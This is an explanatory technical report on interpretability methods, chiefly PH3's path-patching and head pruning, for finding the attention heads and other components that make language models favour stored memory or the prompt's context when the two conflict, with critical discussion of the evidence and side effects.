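# Finding the attention heads, neurons and features that make a language model favour memory or context

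## What is a conflict between a model's memory and its context?

A language model is a neural network that continues a text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. During training, it stores many facts in its weights. Researchers call these stored facts parametric memory, or memory for short. The context is the text that the prompt supplies when someone uses the model, such as a retrieved web page. A knowledge conflict occurs when the context supports a different answer from the one in memory.

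*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example used throughout. The prompt contains the false sentence "The capital of France is Rome", followed by a question about what the capital of France is. The memory answer is "Paris", which the model gives without the false sentence, and the context answer is "Rome".

Several methods try to find the internal parts that push a model towards the memory answer or the context answer, and then weaken or strengthen them. Jin and colleagues' PH3 works on attention heads, IRCAN on feed-forward neurons, and SpARE on features that a sparse autoencoder, a second network, extracts from the model's internal vectors. "Component" means any of these three kinds of part, and "localization" means ranking components by their measured contribution to either answer.

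Whether memory or context gives the better answer depends on the user's situation. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example of Argentina's footballers, who were world champions from 2022 until they lost the 2026 final to Spain. A model whose training ended before that match has an outdated fact in its weights, and a user who pastes in the result wants the model to follow the context. But if someone has planted a false claim in a retrieved page or a prompt injection (text written to hijack a model's behaviour), the user wants the model to rely on its memory. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) therefore treats neither behaviour as always correct and leaves the choice to the user and the application. The same deployed model can meet both cases, so a method that only makes it favour context handles just the first.

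### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all of the models in this literature are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. The model first turns each token into a vector. Each layer then adds something to that vector, and the running total at each token position is the residual stream. For token $i$ at layer $\ell$, Jin and colleagues write

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

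where $a$ is the output of the layer's attention block and $m$ the output of its feed-forward layer. After the last layer, the model compares the final vector with one direction for every entry in its vocabulary. Each comparison yields a score, the logit, and a softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. In the France prompt the decisive vector is the one at the last token, because the model predicts "Paris" or "Rome" from there.

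Attention moves information between token positions. An attention block contains several heads side by side; GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model that recurs in these experiments, has 25 in each of its 48 layers, 1,200 in all. A head computes

$$H = s\,X W_V, \qquad s = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(XW_Q)(XW_K)^{T}}{\sqrt{d/M}}\right)$$

Here $X$ contains the vectors of all the tokens, $d$ is the length of each vector and $M$ is the number of heads in the block. The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine how much weight each position gives to itself and to each earlier position, and $W_V$ determines what information the head carries over. At the end of the France prompt, a head with most of its weight on "Rome" can copy that word forward. A head with its weight on "France" may instead write a vector that raises the logit of "Paris". Researchers would call the first a context head and the second a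 memory head. These names describe only whether the head's output raised the probability of the context answer or the memory answer on the prompts used to find it.

A feed-forward layer works on one position at a time and has no access to the others:

$$m = f\big((x + a)\,W_1\big)\,W_2$$

Multiplying by $W_1$ gives a long list of numbers, and the layer then applies the non-linear function $f$ to each one. Each entry in the resulting list is one neuron. A neuron's value multiplies its own row of $W_2$, so the layer's output is a weighted sum of rows, one per neuron. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, argue that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model store factual associations. On this view, the feed-forward layers store the link between France and Paris, and later attention heads retrieve it. This is one reason different groups have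 looked for the conflict in different parts of the model.

Localization looks feasible because the residual stream is additive. The final vector is the initial embedding plus the output of every head and every feed-forward layer, so one can write down what each of them added. But a head's output also feeds into all the later layers, and its effect on them does not appear in its own term in the sum.

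### Observing a component and intervening on it

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, used both kinds of evidence on the same heads. They began with an observational method, head attribution. They measured how far each head's output at the last token pointed towards the memorized capital and how far towards the city in the prompt, then subtracted one figure from the other. Across the 384 heads of Pythia-1.4b, an open research model, this produced a list of candidates that consistently favoured one of the two answers.

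The researchers then multiplied the value vectors of one candidate head at a time by a number $\alpha$ and let the model answer again. Setting $\alpha = -0.7$ for one memory head made the model switch to the city in the prompt on 86% of the tuning examples where it had answered with the memorized capital. The best context head had a weaker effect. Both heads had stood out in the attribution scores, but only the intervention showed how much their influence on the answer differed.

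Observation can also mislead because a model may contain information that it doesn't use. In *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, which introduced SpARE, Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers on a model's internal vectors to tell prompts with a conflict from prompts without one. The classifiers did best on vectors from the middle layers, so those vectors carry a signal of the conflict. But because the classifiers are not part of the model, their success doesn't show whether the later layers use that signal when the model chooses between "Paris" and "Rome".

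An intervention changes the component, holds the prompt fixed and measures the change in the output. Li and colleagues write the quantity as

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[P\big(y \mid x,\, do(\mathcal{M} = \alpha \mathcal{M})\big) - P(y \mid x)\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the component's output, $y$ is either the memory answer or the context answer, and $do(\cdot)$ is the notation of causal inference for setting a variable by force. With $\alpha = 1$ nothing changes. With $\alpha = 0$ the component is silent, and this is knockout. If knocking out a head lowers the probability of "Paris", the head was contributing to "Paris" on that prompt. Researchers speak of pruning when they leave the head at zero for good.

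Causal tracing, a technique from Meng and colleagues, also intervenes on the model, by restoring a component. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) describes its three runs: a clean run, a run with noise added to the subject (here, "France"), and a noisy run in which one internal vector is restored to its clean value. If the probability of "Paris" recovers, that vector carried information needed for the answer.

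In all such results, a drop after knockout can partly reflect disruption to later layers, because zero is an unusual value for most components and those layers never received such an input in training. The $\mathbb{E}$ in the formula is an average over some set of prompts, so the causal claim covers only those prompts, and extending it to others requires a further assumption.

### Building a conflict

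Most experimenters build their conflicts by first asking the model questions without any context and keeping only those it answers correctly. They then put a false answer into the context. Jin and colleagues, for example, kept "What is the capital of France?" only if the model produced "Paris" unaided.

Skipping the filter can badly distort the results. Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 models on six kinds of fact and also measured recall without any conflict. In the recall test, GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters named a book's author correctly 0% of the time. Under conflict, these models almost never gave the memory answer for books because they didn't have one, which could be mistaken for a strong preference for the context.

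Filters also differ in what they test. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) kept the questions that a model answered correctly when given the original passage. Because a model can pass that filter by reading the answer in the passage, the filter used by Jin and colleagues, which provides no passage, is a stricter test of memory.

The false context comes in two main forms. The first, a substitution conflict, swaps the answer in one short sentence, as in the France example. According to *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024), swapping the answer entity is the most popular way to test systems on conflicting knowledge, though it can damage the passage's grammar. Human graders found 84% of Longpre and colleagues' same-type swaps fluent, compared with 98% of the original passages.

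A coherent conflict puts the false sentence inside a longer passage that supports it. In Li and colleagues' version, a paragraph describes Beijing as the capital of France and its centre of politics and the arts, and praises the city's landmarks. Gemma-2b, a small Google model, named the right capital in 94.1% of their plain prompts, 15.1% of those with a substitution conflict and 1.1% of those with a coherent one. The coherent passage also raised the share of context answers in all 31 models that Fouilhé and colleagues tested. The median increase was 19 percentage points, and in one 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model the share rose from 39% to 97%.

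It is less clear that coherence makes the model favour context. The Beijing paragraph also repeats the false answer three times and words the question differently from the short prompt. Fouilhé and colleagues found that adding just one more copy of the bare false sentence brought every Pythia model to between 85% and 97% context answers. On Pythia-2.8b, 128 tokens of unrelated prose about plant cells raised the share of context answers from 29% to 93%, although the same filler lowered it on many models of other families. "Coherent conflict" is therefore best read as the name of a kind of prompt, because it is not yet known which property of the prompt overrides memory.

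This report often refers to four datasets. World Capital, from Yu and colleagues, pairs 248 countries with the capitals of other countries to give 62,992 prompts like the France example. CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues built to test edits to a model's stored facts, has 21,919 records that each pair a true answer with a false one, as *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) describes. NQ-Swap, from Longpre and colleagues, takes real search questions with a supporting document and replaces the answer throughout the document with another name, date, number or place. MemoTrap asks for a well-known saying with an unusual ending, such as a version of "Better late than never" that ends in "early". Its context is an instruction and its memory is a string of words, unlike in the other three datasets, so success on MemoTrap need not mean success on facts.

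### Counting the answers

The basic measures are shares. Let $f_m$, $f_c$ and $f_o$ be the numbers of memory answers, context answers and other answers. Jin and colleagues report

$$R_M = \frac{f_m}{f_m + f_c + f_o}, \qquad R_C = \frac{f_c}{f_m + f_c + f_o}$$

Answers that follow neither memory nor the context deserve as much attention as the two kinds that papers usually report. A method that only damages the model will also lower $R_M$, because a model that outputs "Berlin" or gibberish no longer outputs "Paris". Longpre and colleagues use a memorization ratio, $f_m/(f_m + f_c)$, which excludes these other answers. If 40 answers in 100 follow memory, 40 follow the context and 20 follow neither, $R_M$ is 40% and the memorization ratio is 50%. Some tests score only the two candidate answers against each other, which makes a third answer impossible.

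Exact match is the share of outputs that agree with a target answer, usually after minor clean-up of case and punctuation. Papers have to state the target because it varies. Zhao and colleagues use the memory answer when they steer towards memory and the context answer when they steer towards context. Li and colleagues use the factually correct answer when they steer towards memory.

These numbers depend on the prompt format as well as the model. Under the question-and-answer format of the France example, the post-trained Qwen3-14B gave the memory answer in 0% of Fouilhé and colleagues' prompts about capitals. When they kept the false sentence but replaced the question with "Of course, the capital of France is" (and likewise for other countries), the figure was 95%. A method that moves $R_M$ by 30 points in one format therefore has a smaller effect than a change of wording can have, and researchers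 who propose such a method need to show that the gain holds in other formats.

### Context-aware decoding, the common baseline

Users can also steer a model without opening it. The simplest way is an instruction to ignore the context, or to rely on it. A stronger baseline is context-aware decoding (CAD), which Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, proposed. CAD runs the model on the question $x$ with the context $c$ and again without it, and compares the two predictions for the next token $y_t$:

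$$y_t \sim \mathrm{softmax}\big[(1+\alpha)\,\mathrm{logit}(y_t \mid c, x, y_{<t}) - \alpha\,\mathrm{logit}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big]$$

The symbol $y_{<t}$ is the tokens generated so far, and this $\alpha$ is different from the one that scales a component. At $\alpha = 0$ the formula reduces to ordinary decoding, and Shi and colleagues set it to 1 for conflict tasks. In an example with invented logits for the France prompt, "Paris" scores 6 and "Rome" 5 with the false sentence, so the model answers "Paris". Without the false sentence, "Paris" scores 7 and "Rome" 1. With $\alpha = 1$, "Paris" gets $2 \times 6 - 7 = 5$ and "Rome" gets $2 \times 5 - 1 = 9$. The answer changes to "Rome" because the false sentence raised its logit so much, even though it was still behind "Paris".

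On NQ-Swap, context-aware decoding (CAD) raised LLaMA-30B's rate of exact matches with the context answer from 9.6% to 37.7%. It also raised the score on the unaltered questions from 23.8% to 34.0%, so part of the gain comes from the model using the passage more closely in general, whether or not there is a conflict. CAD runs the model twice for every token.

Answers that match neither the model's memory nor the context need to be counted too, because an intervention can make them more common. When Jin and colleagues applied context-aware decoding (CAD) to Pythia-6.9B on the World Capital dataset, memory answers fell from 53.3% to 14.3%, but context answers rose only from 46.6% to 55.1%. The remaining 30.6% of answers matched neither.

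Jin and colleagues also point out that CAD cannot directly strengthen memory. Setting $\alpha$ to $-1$ removes the context term, which is equivalent to deleting the document. This doesn't help a user who wants the model to disregard one false sentence and still use the rest of the page. The main practical promise of the component methods is that they could strengthen either memory or context without changing the prompt. For strengthening context, they have to outperform CAD to justify the work of localization.

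### Three claims about components

The methods depend on a rarely stated assumption that a component, once found, is a fixed part with a fixed job. This assumption combines three claims, any one of which could be true while the other two are false.

The single-role claim is that a given component always favours memory or always favours context. Jin and colleagues suggest that memory heads and context heads "may serve in a mutually exclusive capacity" during conflicts. Yu and colleagues were more cautious, noting that promoting the memorized answer may not be the only role of the head they found, and that other heads may have the same role. It would count against the claim if a head promoted the memorized answer, "Paris", after a one-sentence conflict but the context's answer, "Rome", after a paragraph-long one.

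Components transfer across tasks if those found on one dataset still steer the model on another. Jin and colleagues ranked heads on World Capital alone, pruned the same heads on questions about languages, countries and continents, and concluded that they had identified "universal" memory and context heads. A head could fail to transfer because it has no influence on questions about athletes or company founders, even if it never switches between favouring memory and favouring context.

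The remaining claim is that a component keeps its role when the model is trained further, as in the post-training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. If it does, one search on the base model would be enough for all the models trained from it. Fouilhé and colleagues found that the balance of answers, at least, does shift. Averaged over six kinds of fact, the Instruct versions of the Ministral-3 models gave memory answers 20.9 points more often than their base versions, while post-trained Qwen3 models gave them 12.7 points less often than theirs. The same heads could be doing the same jobs at a different strength, or other heads could have taken over, and these figures can't distinguish the two because they describe only outputs.

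## How does PH3 find attention heads that favour memory or context?

PH3, short for "Pruning Head via PatH PatcHing", scores every attention head in a model and then sets a small share of the heads to zero. Jin and colleagues arrived at the method after six experiments on two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. The experiments all use prompts about capitals and narrow the search from whole blocks to single heads.

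### Knocking out blocks

The false sentence in the France prompt contains a subject ("France"), a relation ("the capital of") and an answer ("Rome"), and the question repeats the subject and the relation. Jin and colleagues set the attention output to zero across five neighbouring layers, at one of these five parts at a time or at the last token, and measured how much the probability of the model's original answer changed. They did the same with the feed-forward layers.

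In GPT-2 XL, feed-forward knockouts had a large effect in the early layers and little or none in the late ones. Attention was crucial at the last token in the middle and late layers.

Knocking out a block can show that it matters, but not what it adds. The researchers therefore took the vector that each attention block adds at the last token and compared that vector alone with the vocabulary, as if it were the model's final vector. If the top word matched the model's eventual answer, they counted the block as having extracted the answer. Attention blocks met this criterion far more often than feed-forward layers, mainly in the second half of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers.

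### Blocking attention to parts of the prompt

Jin and colleagues next tested where the last token gets its information. They set its attention weights on one part of the prompt to zero, nine layers at a time, so that no head in those layers could carry information directly from that part to the last token.

In the early to middle layers, blocking the question's relation made the model's answer less likely. Blocking the question's subject had the same effect in slightly later layers. From the middle layers on, blocking parts of the false sentence also changed the answer's probability, but the direction depended on the part. On prompts where GPT-2 XL answered "Paris", blocking "Rome" in the false sentence made "Paris" more likely, while blocking "France" made it less likely. The false sentence therefore supplies both the wrong answer and a copy of the subject that the model uses to retrieve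 the right one. Deleting the sentence removes both, which is one reason why it is a different intervention from strengthening memory.

Jin and colleagues combine these results into an account with three stages:

1. Early feed-forward layers enrich the vectors at the subject and at the stated answer with related information.
2. Attention passes the question's relation, and then its subject, to the last token.
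3. In later layers, some heads extract "Paris" from the subject and others extract "Rome" from the false sentence. The conflict arises here, because both answers arrive at the same position.

GPT-J showed similar patterns. The first stage also fits Meng and colleagues' view that feed-forward layers store facts, although the knockouts show only that the early layers are needed, not what they contain.

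Another experiment complicates the third stage. The researchers put a true sentence, with Paris as the capital of France, before the false one, with Rome as the capital. GPT-2 XL then gave the answer that matched its memory 97.6% of the time. But when they blocked attention again, they found that the last token now copied "Paris" from the true sentence instead of extracting it from "France". The same answer can therefore come from two sources, and a head that is important for "Paris" on one prompt may contribute little on another.

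### Scoring heads by their gradients

To get from blocks to single heads, Jin and colleagues first used a score based on gradients. For a head with output $H$, a prompt $x$ and a target answer $y$, it is

$$I = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left|\,H^{T}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(y \mid x)}{\partial H}\right|$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, which is small when the model gives $y$ a high probability. The product between the bars is a linear estimate of how much the loss would change if the head's output shrank to zero.

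The researchers took prompts that the model had answered from memory and computed $I$ twice for each head, first with "Paris" as the target and then with "Rome". The difference between the two values is the head's memory score. They computed the context score the same way, using prompts that the model had answered from the context. High-scoring heads of both kinds appeared in the middle and late layers.

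As a check, the researchers labelled the top 5% of heads on each score (60 of GPT-2 XL's 1,200) as memory heads or context heads, and picked another 5% at random. They then tested which answer each head's own output favoured. Memory heads and context heads differed clearly in how often they extracted each answer. Based on this result and the score maps, the researchers suggest that the two kinds of head have mutually exclusive roles.

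The gradient score is an absolute value, so a head that pushes "Paris" down gets the same $I$ as one that pushes it up equally hard. Jin and colleagues give a different reason for abandoning the score, which is that the gradient at one head mixes that head's contribution with the influence of other heads. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, object more generally that gradients describe the effect of a small change in a head's output, which can be a poor guide to the effect of removing the head in a highly non-linear network.

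### Path patching

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced path patching in *Interpretability in the Wild* to separate a head's direct effect on the output from its effects through other heads. They studied how GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They ran the model on such a sentence but replaced one head's output with its output on a similar sentence with three unrelated names. They let the replacement affect the final logits only along paths that avoid other attention heads. If the logit for "Mary" then fell relative to the logit for "John", the head had been helping to produce "Mary".

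Replacing any of three late heads greatly reduced the lead. Replacing either of two others greatly increased it, because those heads normally make the name they attend to less likely. Path patching therefore shows the sign of a head's effect, which the gradient score discards.

Path patching also works for groups of heads. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, tested the hypothesis that two heads in a small two-layer model were unimportant. Patching the paths through them changed the loss by 0.702 per token on average, which is evidence against the hypothesis.

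Jin and colleagues adapted the technique to knowledge conflicts. To compute the context score of one head, they run the model three times:

1. They run the original prompt, which contains "The capital of France is Rome" and the question, and record the output of every head.
2. They run a corrupted prompt, in which a special token for an unknown word replaces "Rome", and record every head again.
3. They run the original prompt once more with all heads frozen at their outputs from step 1, except the target head, whose output they take from step 2. They then measure how the prediction has changed.

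The score of head $h$ in layer $\ell$ is

$$S_c^{\ell,h} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\big(P_x(a_c) - P_x(a_m)\big) - \big(P_{\tilde{x}}(a_c) - P_{\tilde{x}}(a_m)\big)\Big]$$

Here $a_c$ is the context answer and $a_m$ the memory answer. $P_x$ stands for the probabilities on the original prompt and $P_{\tilde{x}}$ for those in the patched run of step 3. (The accompanying text speaks of a change in logits, but the formula uses probabilities, and so does the example below.)

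Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives "Rome" a probability of 0.60 and "Paris" 0.30 on the original prompt. After patching one head, "Rome" falls to 0.35 and "Paris" rises to 0.50. The score is

$$(0.60 - 0.30) - (0.35 - 0.50) = 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.45$$

Without this head's information about "Rome", the context answer goes from leading by 30 points to trailing by 15, so the head strongly favours context. Now suppose patching a different head moves "Rome" to 0.70 and "Paris" to 0.20. Its score is $0.30 - 0.50 = -0.20$, which means its normal output reduces the context answer's lead.

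The memory score $S_m$ swaps the two answers in the formula and also uses a different corruption. The unknown-word token now replaces "France" in both the false sentence and the question, while "Rome" stays in place. The two scores are therefore not mirror images. For example, a head might only extract "Paris" from "France". When the researchers remove "Rome" from the prompt, "France" is still there, so this head's output may hardly change. Its context score could then be close to zero even though the head works against the context. The most negative context scores might instead belong to heads that respond to "Rome" by suppressing it, like the two name-suppressing heads that Wang and colleagues found. This is an inference from the design of the score, as Jin and colleagues did not separate the two cases.

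Path patching also takes more compute than the gradient score. One backward pass gives the gradients for all heads, but step 3 must be run separately for each head, or 1,200 times per prompt in GPT-2 XL.

### Which heads PH3 sets to zero

To make a model favour context, PH3 ranks all heads by $S_c$, starting with the most negative, and sets the outputs of the first $k$ per cent to zero. To make it favour memory, PH3 does the same with $S_m$. In the example above, the head with a score of −0.20 could be pruned to favour context, and the head with 0.45 would stay. Pruning doesn't change the model's weights, so a user can turn it off.

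Jin and colleagues chose $k$ by trying 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 15 on a development set of 200 examples. Pruning 5% of the heads usually worked well for conflicts, and 3% for questions with retrieved passages. *CUB* (2025), a benchmark of methods for controlling how models use context, reimplements PH3 and also tunes the number of heads on validation data from each dataset. So even if the ranking carries over to a new task, the user still needs some examples from that task to set $k$.

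The effect of pruning is hard to predict from the scores because the two procedures differ in several ways. Scoring replaces the value of a single head with one that the model produced on a similar prompt, and freezes all the other heads. Pruning sets dozens of heads to zero together and lets every later head react. Wang and colleagues found backup heads that began to copy the name only after the heads that normally do so were knocked out. Scoring can't detect such a takeover because it freezes the other heads. Li and colleagues also report that interventions which help individually can counteract each other when combined. The development set is therefore important, because it tests whether removing the heads together has the desired effect.

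### Results on capitals

Jin and colleagues tested PH3 on eight models, from GPT-2 XL to the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA2, and compared it with three baselines. The "Instruction" baseline adds a sentence to the prompt telling the model to use its memory and ignore the context, or the reverse. Context-aware decoding (CAD) can only strengthen the influence of context. "Gradient" prunes heads as PH3 does but ranks them by the gradient score. The table gives the share of memory answers when the aim was to increase them, and likewise for context answers. The means for the baselines and the combined method are calculated from the results for individual models.

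| Aim | Method | GPT-2 XL | LLaMA2-7B | Mean of eight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More memory | None | 59.2% | 46.3% | 49.7% |
| | Instruction | 12.5% | 36.0% | 20.8% |
| | Gradient | 72.4% | 81.0% | 72.1% |
| | PH3 | 97.9% | 98.1% | 93.7% |
| More context | None | 40.8% | 53.7% | 50.3% |
| | Instruction | 87.5% | 96.6% | 85.3% |
| | CAD | 65.6% | 95.5% | 77.7% |
| | Gradient | 49.0% | 63.2% | 55.5% |
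| | PH3 | 68.9% | 97.4% | 88.8% |
| | PH3 and instruction | 95.1% | 98.8% | 98.4% |

On average, PH3 raised memory answers by 44.0 percentage points and context answers by 38.5. The memory result is more impressive because asking the models to ignore the context reduced memory answers in all eight, from 60.6% to 0.4% in LLaMA2-13B. But prompting is a weak baseline here, since GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and the OPT and Pythia models weren't trained to follow instructions. An instruction might work much better on a current assistant.

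PH3 was better than CAD at making models favour context on all eight models, although the margin was only about one point on LLaMA2-13B and two on LLaMA2-7B. It also needs one run of the model per token, where CAD needs two. A plain instruction came closer to PH3 than CAD did. It averaged 85.3%, 3.5 points below PH3, and did better than PH3 on GPT-2 XL, Pythia-12B and LLaMA2-13B. Someone who only wants these models to follow the prompt would get most of the benefit by adding that one-sentence instruction. Combining the instruction with PH3 worked best, which suggests that the two don't simply duplicate each other.

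The comparison with the gradient baseline supports the switch to path patching. Both methods prune heads, and Jin and colleagues tuned $k$ for both. Yet ranking by gradients barely raised the share of context answers on average, and on Pythia-12B it lowered that share from 40.3% to 19.6%. The choice of heads therefore matters, and PH3's effect can't come just from making the model smaller.

Without pruning, the models' answers on this dataset almost always matched either memory or context. PH3 made answers that matched neither more common in all eight models and in both directions, though usually by only a few percentage points. After pruning, they made up 1.5% of GPT-2 XL's output in the memory direction and 3.6% in the context direction. The highest rate was 11.6%, for Pythia-6.9B in the context direction, compared with 30.6% for CAD on the same model.

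All these figures come from the relation the researchers used to score the heads. Their results were less consistent when they tested the same heads on other relations and on longer documents.

### Results on Natural Questions

The capital prompts are artificial, so Jin and colleagues also tested 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, the collection of real search queries behind NQ-Swap. Each question came with the top five retrieved passages, at least one of them relevant. They pruned heads they had found with the capital prompts to make GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and OPT-2.7B favour context. They then measured recall, which here means whether the model's output contains the correct answer.

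Pruning 3% of heads raised recall from 45.6% to 52.2% in GPT-2 XL, from 54.8% to 58.6% in GPT-J and from 51.4% to 55.4% in OPT-2.7B, an average gain of 4.8 points. Jin and colleagues credit PH3 with 6.2 points, but that figure matches the runs that combined PH3 with an instruction. The instruction alone added 2.4 points, and CAD lowered recall slightly on average.

The gain also depended on $k$. At 5%, the share that usually worked well on conflicts, the average improvement fell to 2.6 points. The researchers didn't build these prompts to contradict the model's memory, so the higher recall is good evidence that pruning can help a model answer from passages, but weaker evidence of what happens when memory and context disagree.

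### Do opposite effects mean exclusive roles?

PH3 steers these models well on prompts about capital cities. This doesn't establish that some heads serve memory and others serve context, and the score is not suited to testing that claim.

The score can mislead because it compares two answers that compete for probability. In an invented example, suppose a head adds 2 to the logit of "Rome" and 1 to the logit of "Paris", and only these two answers have any real chance. With the head in place, both logits are 5, so each answer has a probability of 0.50. Without it, the logits are 3 for "Rome" and 4 for "Paris", and the probabilities are 0.27 and 0.73. The head's context score is therefore 0.46, which makes it look like a pure context head that suppresses "Paris", even though it raises the logits of both answers. The closer the two probabilities come to adding up to 1, the more a gain for one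 answer has to come from the other, so the measure itself produces some of the opposition in the score maps.

Averaging hides a different kind of mixed role, in which a head favours context on some prompts and memory on others. A head that scores +0.5 on six prompts out of ten and −0.3 on the other four averages +0.18, so PH3 would treat it as favouring context. Li and colleagues found heads that favour context after a one-sentence conflict and memory after a coherent passage. PH3 can still succeed without exclusive heads, as long as removing a group of heads together shifts most of the answers in the desired direction on the prompts at hand.

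Experiment six, in which the researchers examined the heads' own outputs, is better evidence because the top word in a head's output either is the memory answer or isn't. But it too compares rates between groups of heads, and the groups could differ clearly even if many individual heads extract "Paris" on some prompts and "Rome" on others.

### What zeroing a head does to the model

Knocking out a head can affect the model in two ways, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information the model needed, while spoofing inserts a replacement value that disrupts the later layers, for instance because it conflicts with what other components supply.

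To estimate how much spoofing contributes, they replaced each component of GPT-2 small with the constant that did the least damage on the Mary and John task. Any constant removes all information about the prompt, so the extra damage from zero must come from spoofing. For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero.

Wang and colleagues had already found that replacing a head's output with zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the head's average output as a constant. They therefore used the head's average output on similar prompts. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) also favours averages, or outputs from another prompt, because both keep the model closer to its usual activations. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of reasoning models, uses zeros but treats a large effect only as evidence that the heads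 are necessary "under complete removal".

This criticism applies mainly to PH3's early block knockouts and final pruning, which use zeros. The ranking of heads is fairly safe from it, because path patching takes its replacement values from a run on a corrupted prompt. The low share of third answers on capitals shows that zeroing the selected heads didn't reduce the models to gibberish there, but it doesn't show why the answers changed. Pruning might remove the information that produced "Rome", or it might push the later layers into a state that happens to favour "Paris". Replacing the same heads' outputs with their averages would help distinguish these explanations, but Jin and colleagues report no such comparison.

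### Unmeasured side effects

Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their task is simple, and they leave for later work prompts that contain irrelevant information or require reasoning with both memory and context. They also note that the heads may have other functions, such as tracking dependencies across the whole text, and that pruning could harm the model's original abilities, an impact they describe as unexplored.

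That is a serious gap for a method meant for deployed models. The Natural Questions result is some reassurance, since recall went up after pruning, but it covers only one kind of task and only pruning towards context. A simple further test would have been to ask a model pruned towards context for the capital of France, with no false sentence in the prompt. If the model could no longer answer "Paris", PH3 would have damaged its memory and not just its tendency to rely on it. The reverse test would be to have a model pruned towards memory answer from a passage about something absent from its training data.

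More recent work gives reason to expect side effects. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, looked for the attention heads and feed-forward blocks that matter most on each of six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five models. They then zeroed the components found for one task and measured accuracy on all six. Zeroing a task's own components lowered its accuracy more than zeroing another task's components did, by only 0.7 percentage points under one of their two search methods and by 5.4 points under the other.

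None of the six tasks is a knowledge conflict, and much of the overlap came from feed-forward blocks, which PH3 doesn't prune, so the result doesn't prove that PH3 does similar damage. But in Llama-3.2-3B, Li and Subramani also examined the few attention heads the tasks shared and found that they had general-purpose roles. They also compared each set of components with a random set of the same size and type, a control missing from PH3's main results. Pruning a random 5% of heads and comparing that model with the PH3-pruned one on unrelated tasks would show how much of any lost ability is specific to the heads PH3 selects.

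## Do other methods find the same heads, and what do those heads do?

PH3's list of heads comes from one score and one kind of prompt. If memory heads and context heads are real parts of a model, other reasonable search methods should find mostly the same ones. At least three other groups have searched, each with its own method, though two of them used models that are now mainly of historical interest.

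### Scaling one head at a time

Yu and colleagues published first, in 2023, and searched Pythia-2.8b and GPT-2 XL as well as Pythia-1.4b. Written as a formula, their head-attribution score is

$$\Delta_h = v_h \cdot u_m - v_h \cdot u_c$$

where $v_h$ is the vector that head $h$ adds at the last token, and $u_m$ and $u_c$ are the vocabulary directions of the memory answer and the context answer. Unlike PH3's score, this one needs no corrupted prompt and no patched run. The researchers scored the heads on 200 prompts and kept one memory head and one context head per model, whereas PH3 prunes dozens.

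The memory head that flipped most of the tuning examples in Pythia-1.4b was 15.7 (layer 15, head 7). Applying the same negative weight to this head on the whole World Capital dataset raised context answers from 26% to 86.2% and cut memory answers from 43% to 4%. Before the intervention, the model gave the memory answer more often for countries that were common in its training data, but afterwards it no longer did. The other interventions did much less. Turning the same head up raised memory answers only to 50%, and turning up the context head raised context answers by 12 percentage points.

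A negative weight changes a head's contribution more than a knockout does. If a head normally adds 2 to the logit of "Paris", a knockout removes those 2, while a weight of −0.7 removes them and subtracts another 1.4. So the 86.2% measures how much influence the head can have when its output is reversed, and the memory answer may normally depend on the head much less.

To find out what head 15.7 does, Yu and colleagues broke its weights down into the main directions in which it can write and compared each direction with the vocabulary. Many of the closest words were geographical, such as "Italian", "Greece" and "Kansas", while the context head showed no such pattern. They concluded that the head promotes geographical information rather than a general notion of truth. On CounterFact, which covers a wider range of subjects, the same intervention made both memory answers and context answers rarer.

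The word lists show the subject matter of the head's output but not whether the head promotes or suppresses those words, because the technique behind the lists (singular value decomposition) determines each direction only up to its sign.

The model's full answers suggest that part of the head's normal effect could be to suppress copying from the prompt, which is different from retrieving "Paris". Before the intervention, 7,961 answers began with "The capital of" and the country's name, as the false sentence does. With the head reversed, 57,440 did, and 92% of those gave the context answer. The model had started to repeat the prompt's sentence. Yu and colleagues suggest, as an untested hypothesis, that turning the head down helps the model copy.

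With another sample of prompts, the same procedure found head 11.11 instead of 15.7. Head 11.11 had a similar effect on the answers but no clear link to geography.

### Heads that suppress copying

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu and colleagues (2024) tracked the memory answer and the context answer through the layers of GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B. They built 10,000 prompts from CounterFact in the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". In this example, the memory answer is "Apple" and the context answer is "Google". GPT-2 small favoured the context answer on 96% of the prompts.

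The researchers used the logit lens, which compares the residual stream with the vocabulary after each layer. In GPT-2 small's early layers, the memory answer was strongest at the subject ("iPhone") and the context answer at the false answer. At the last token, the context answer pulled ahead only after the fifth of 12 layers, and attention blocks contributed more to its lead than feed-forward layers. This agrees with PH3's block knockouts. Fouilhé and colleagues also found that, in every model family they tested, the two answers separate decisively only in the second half of the network.

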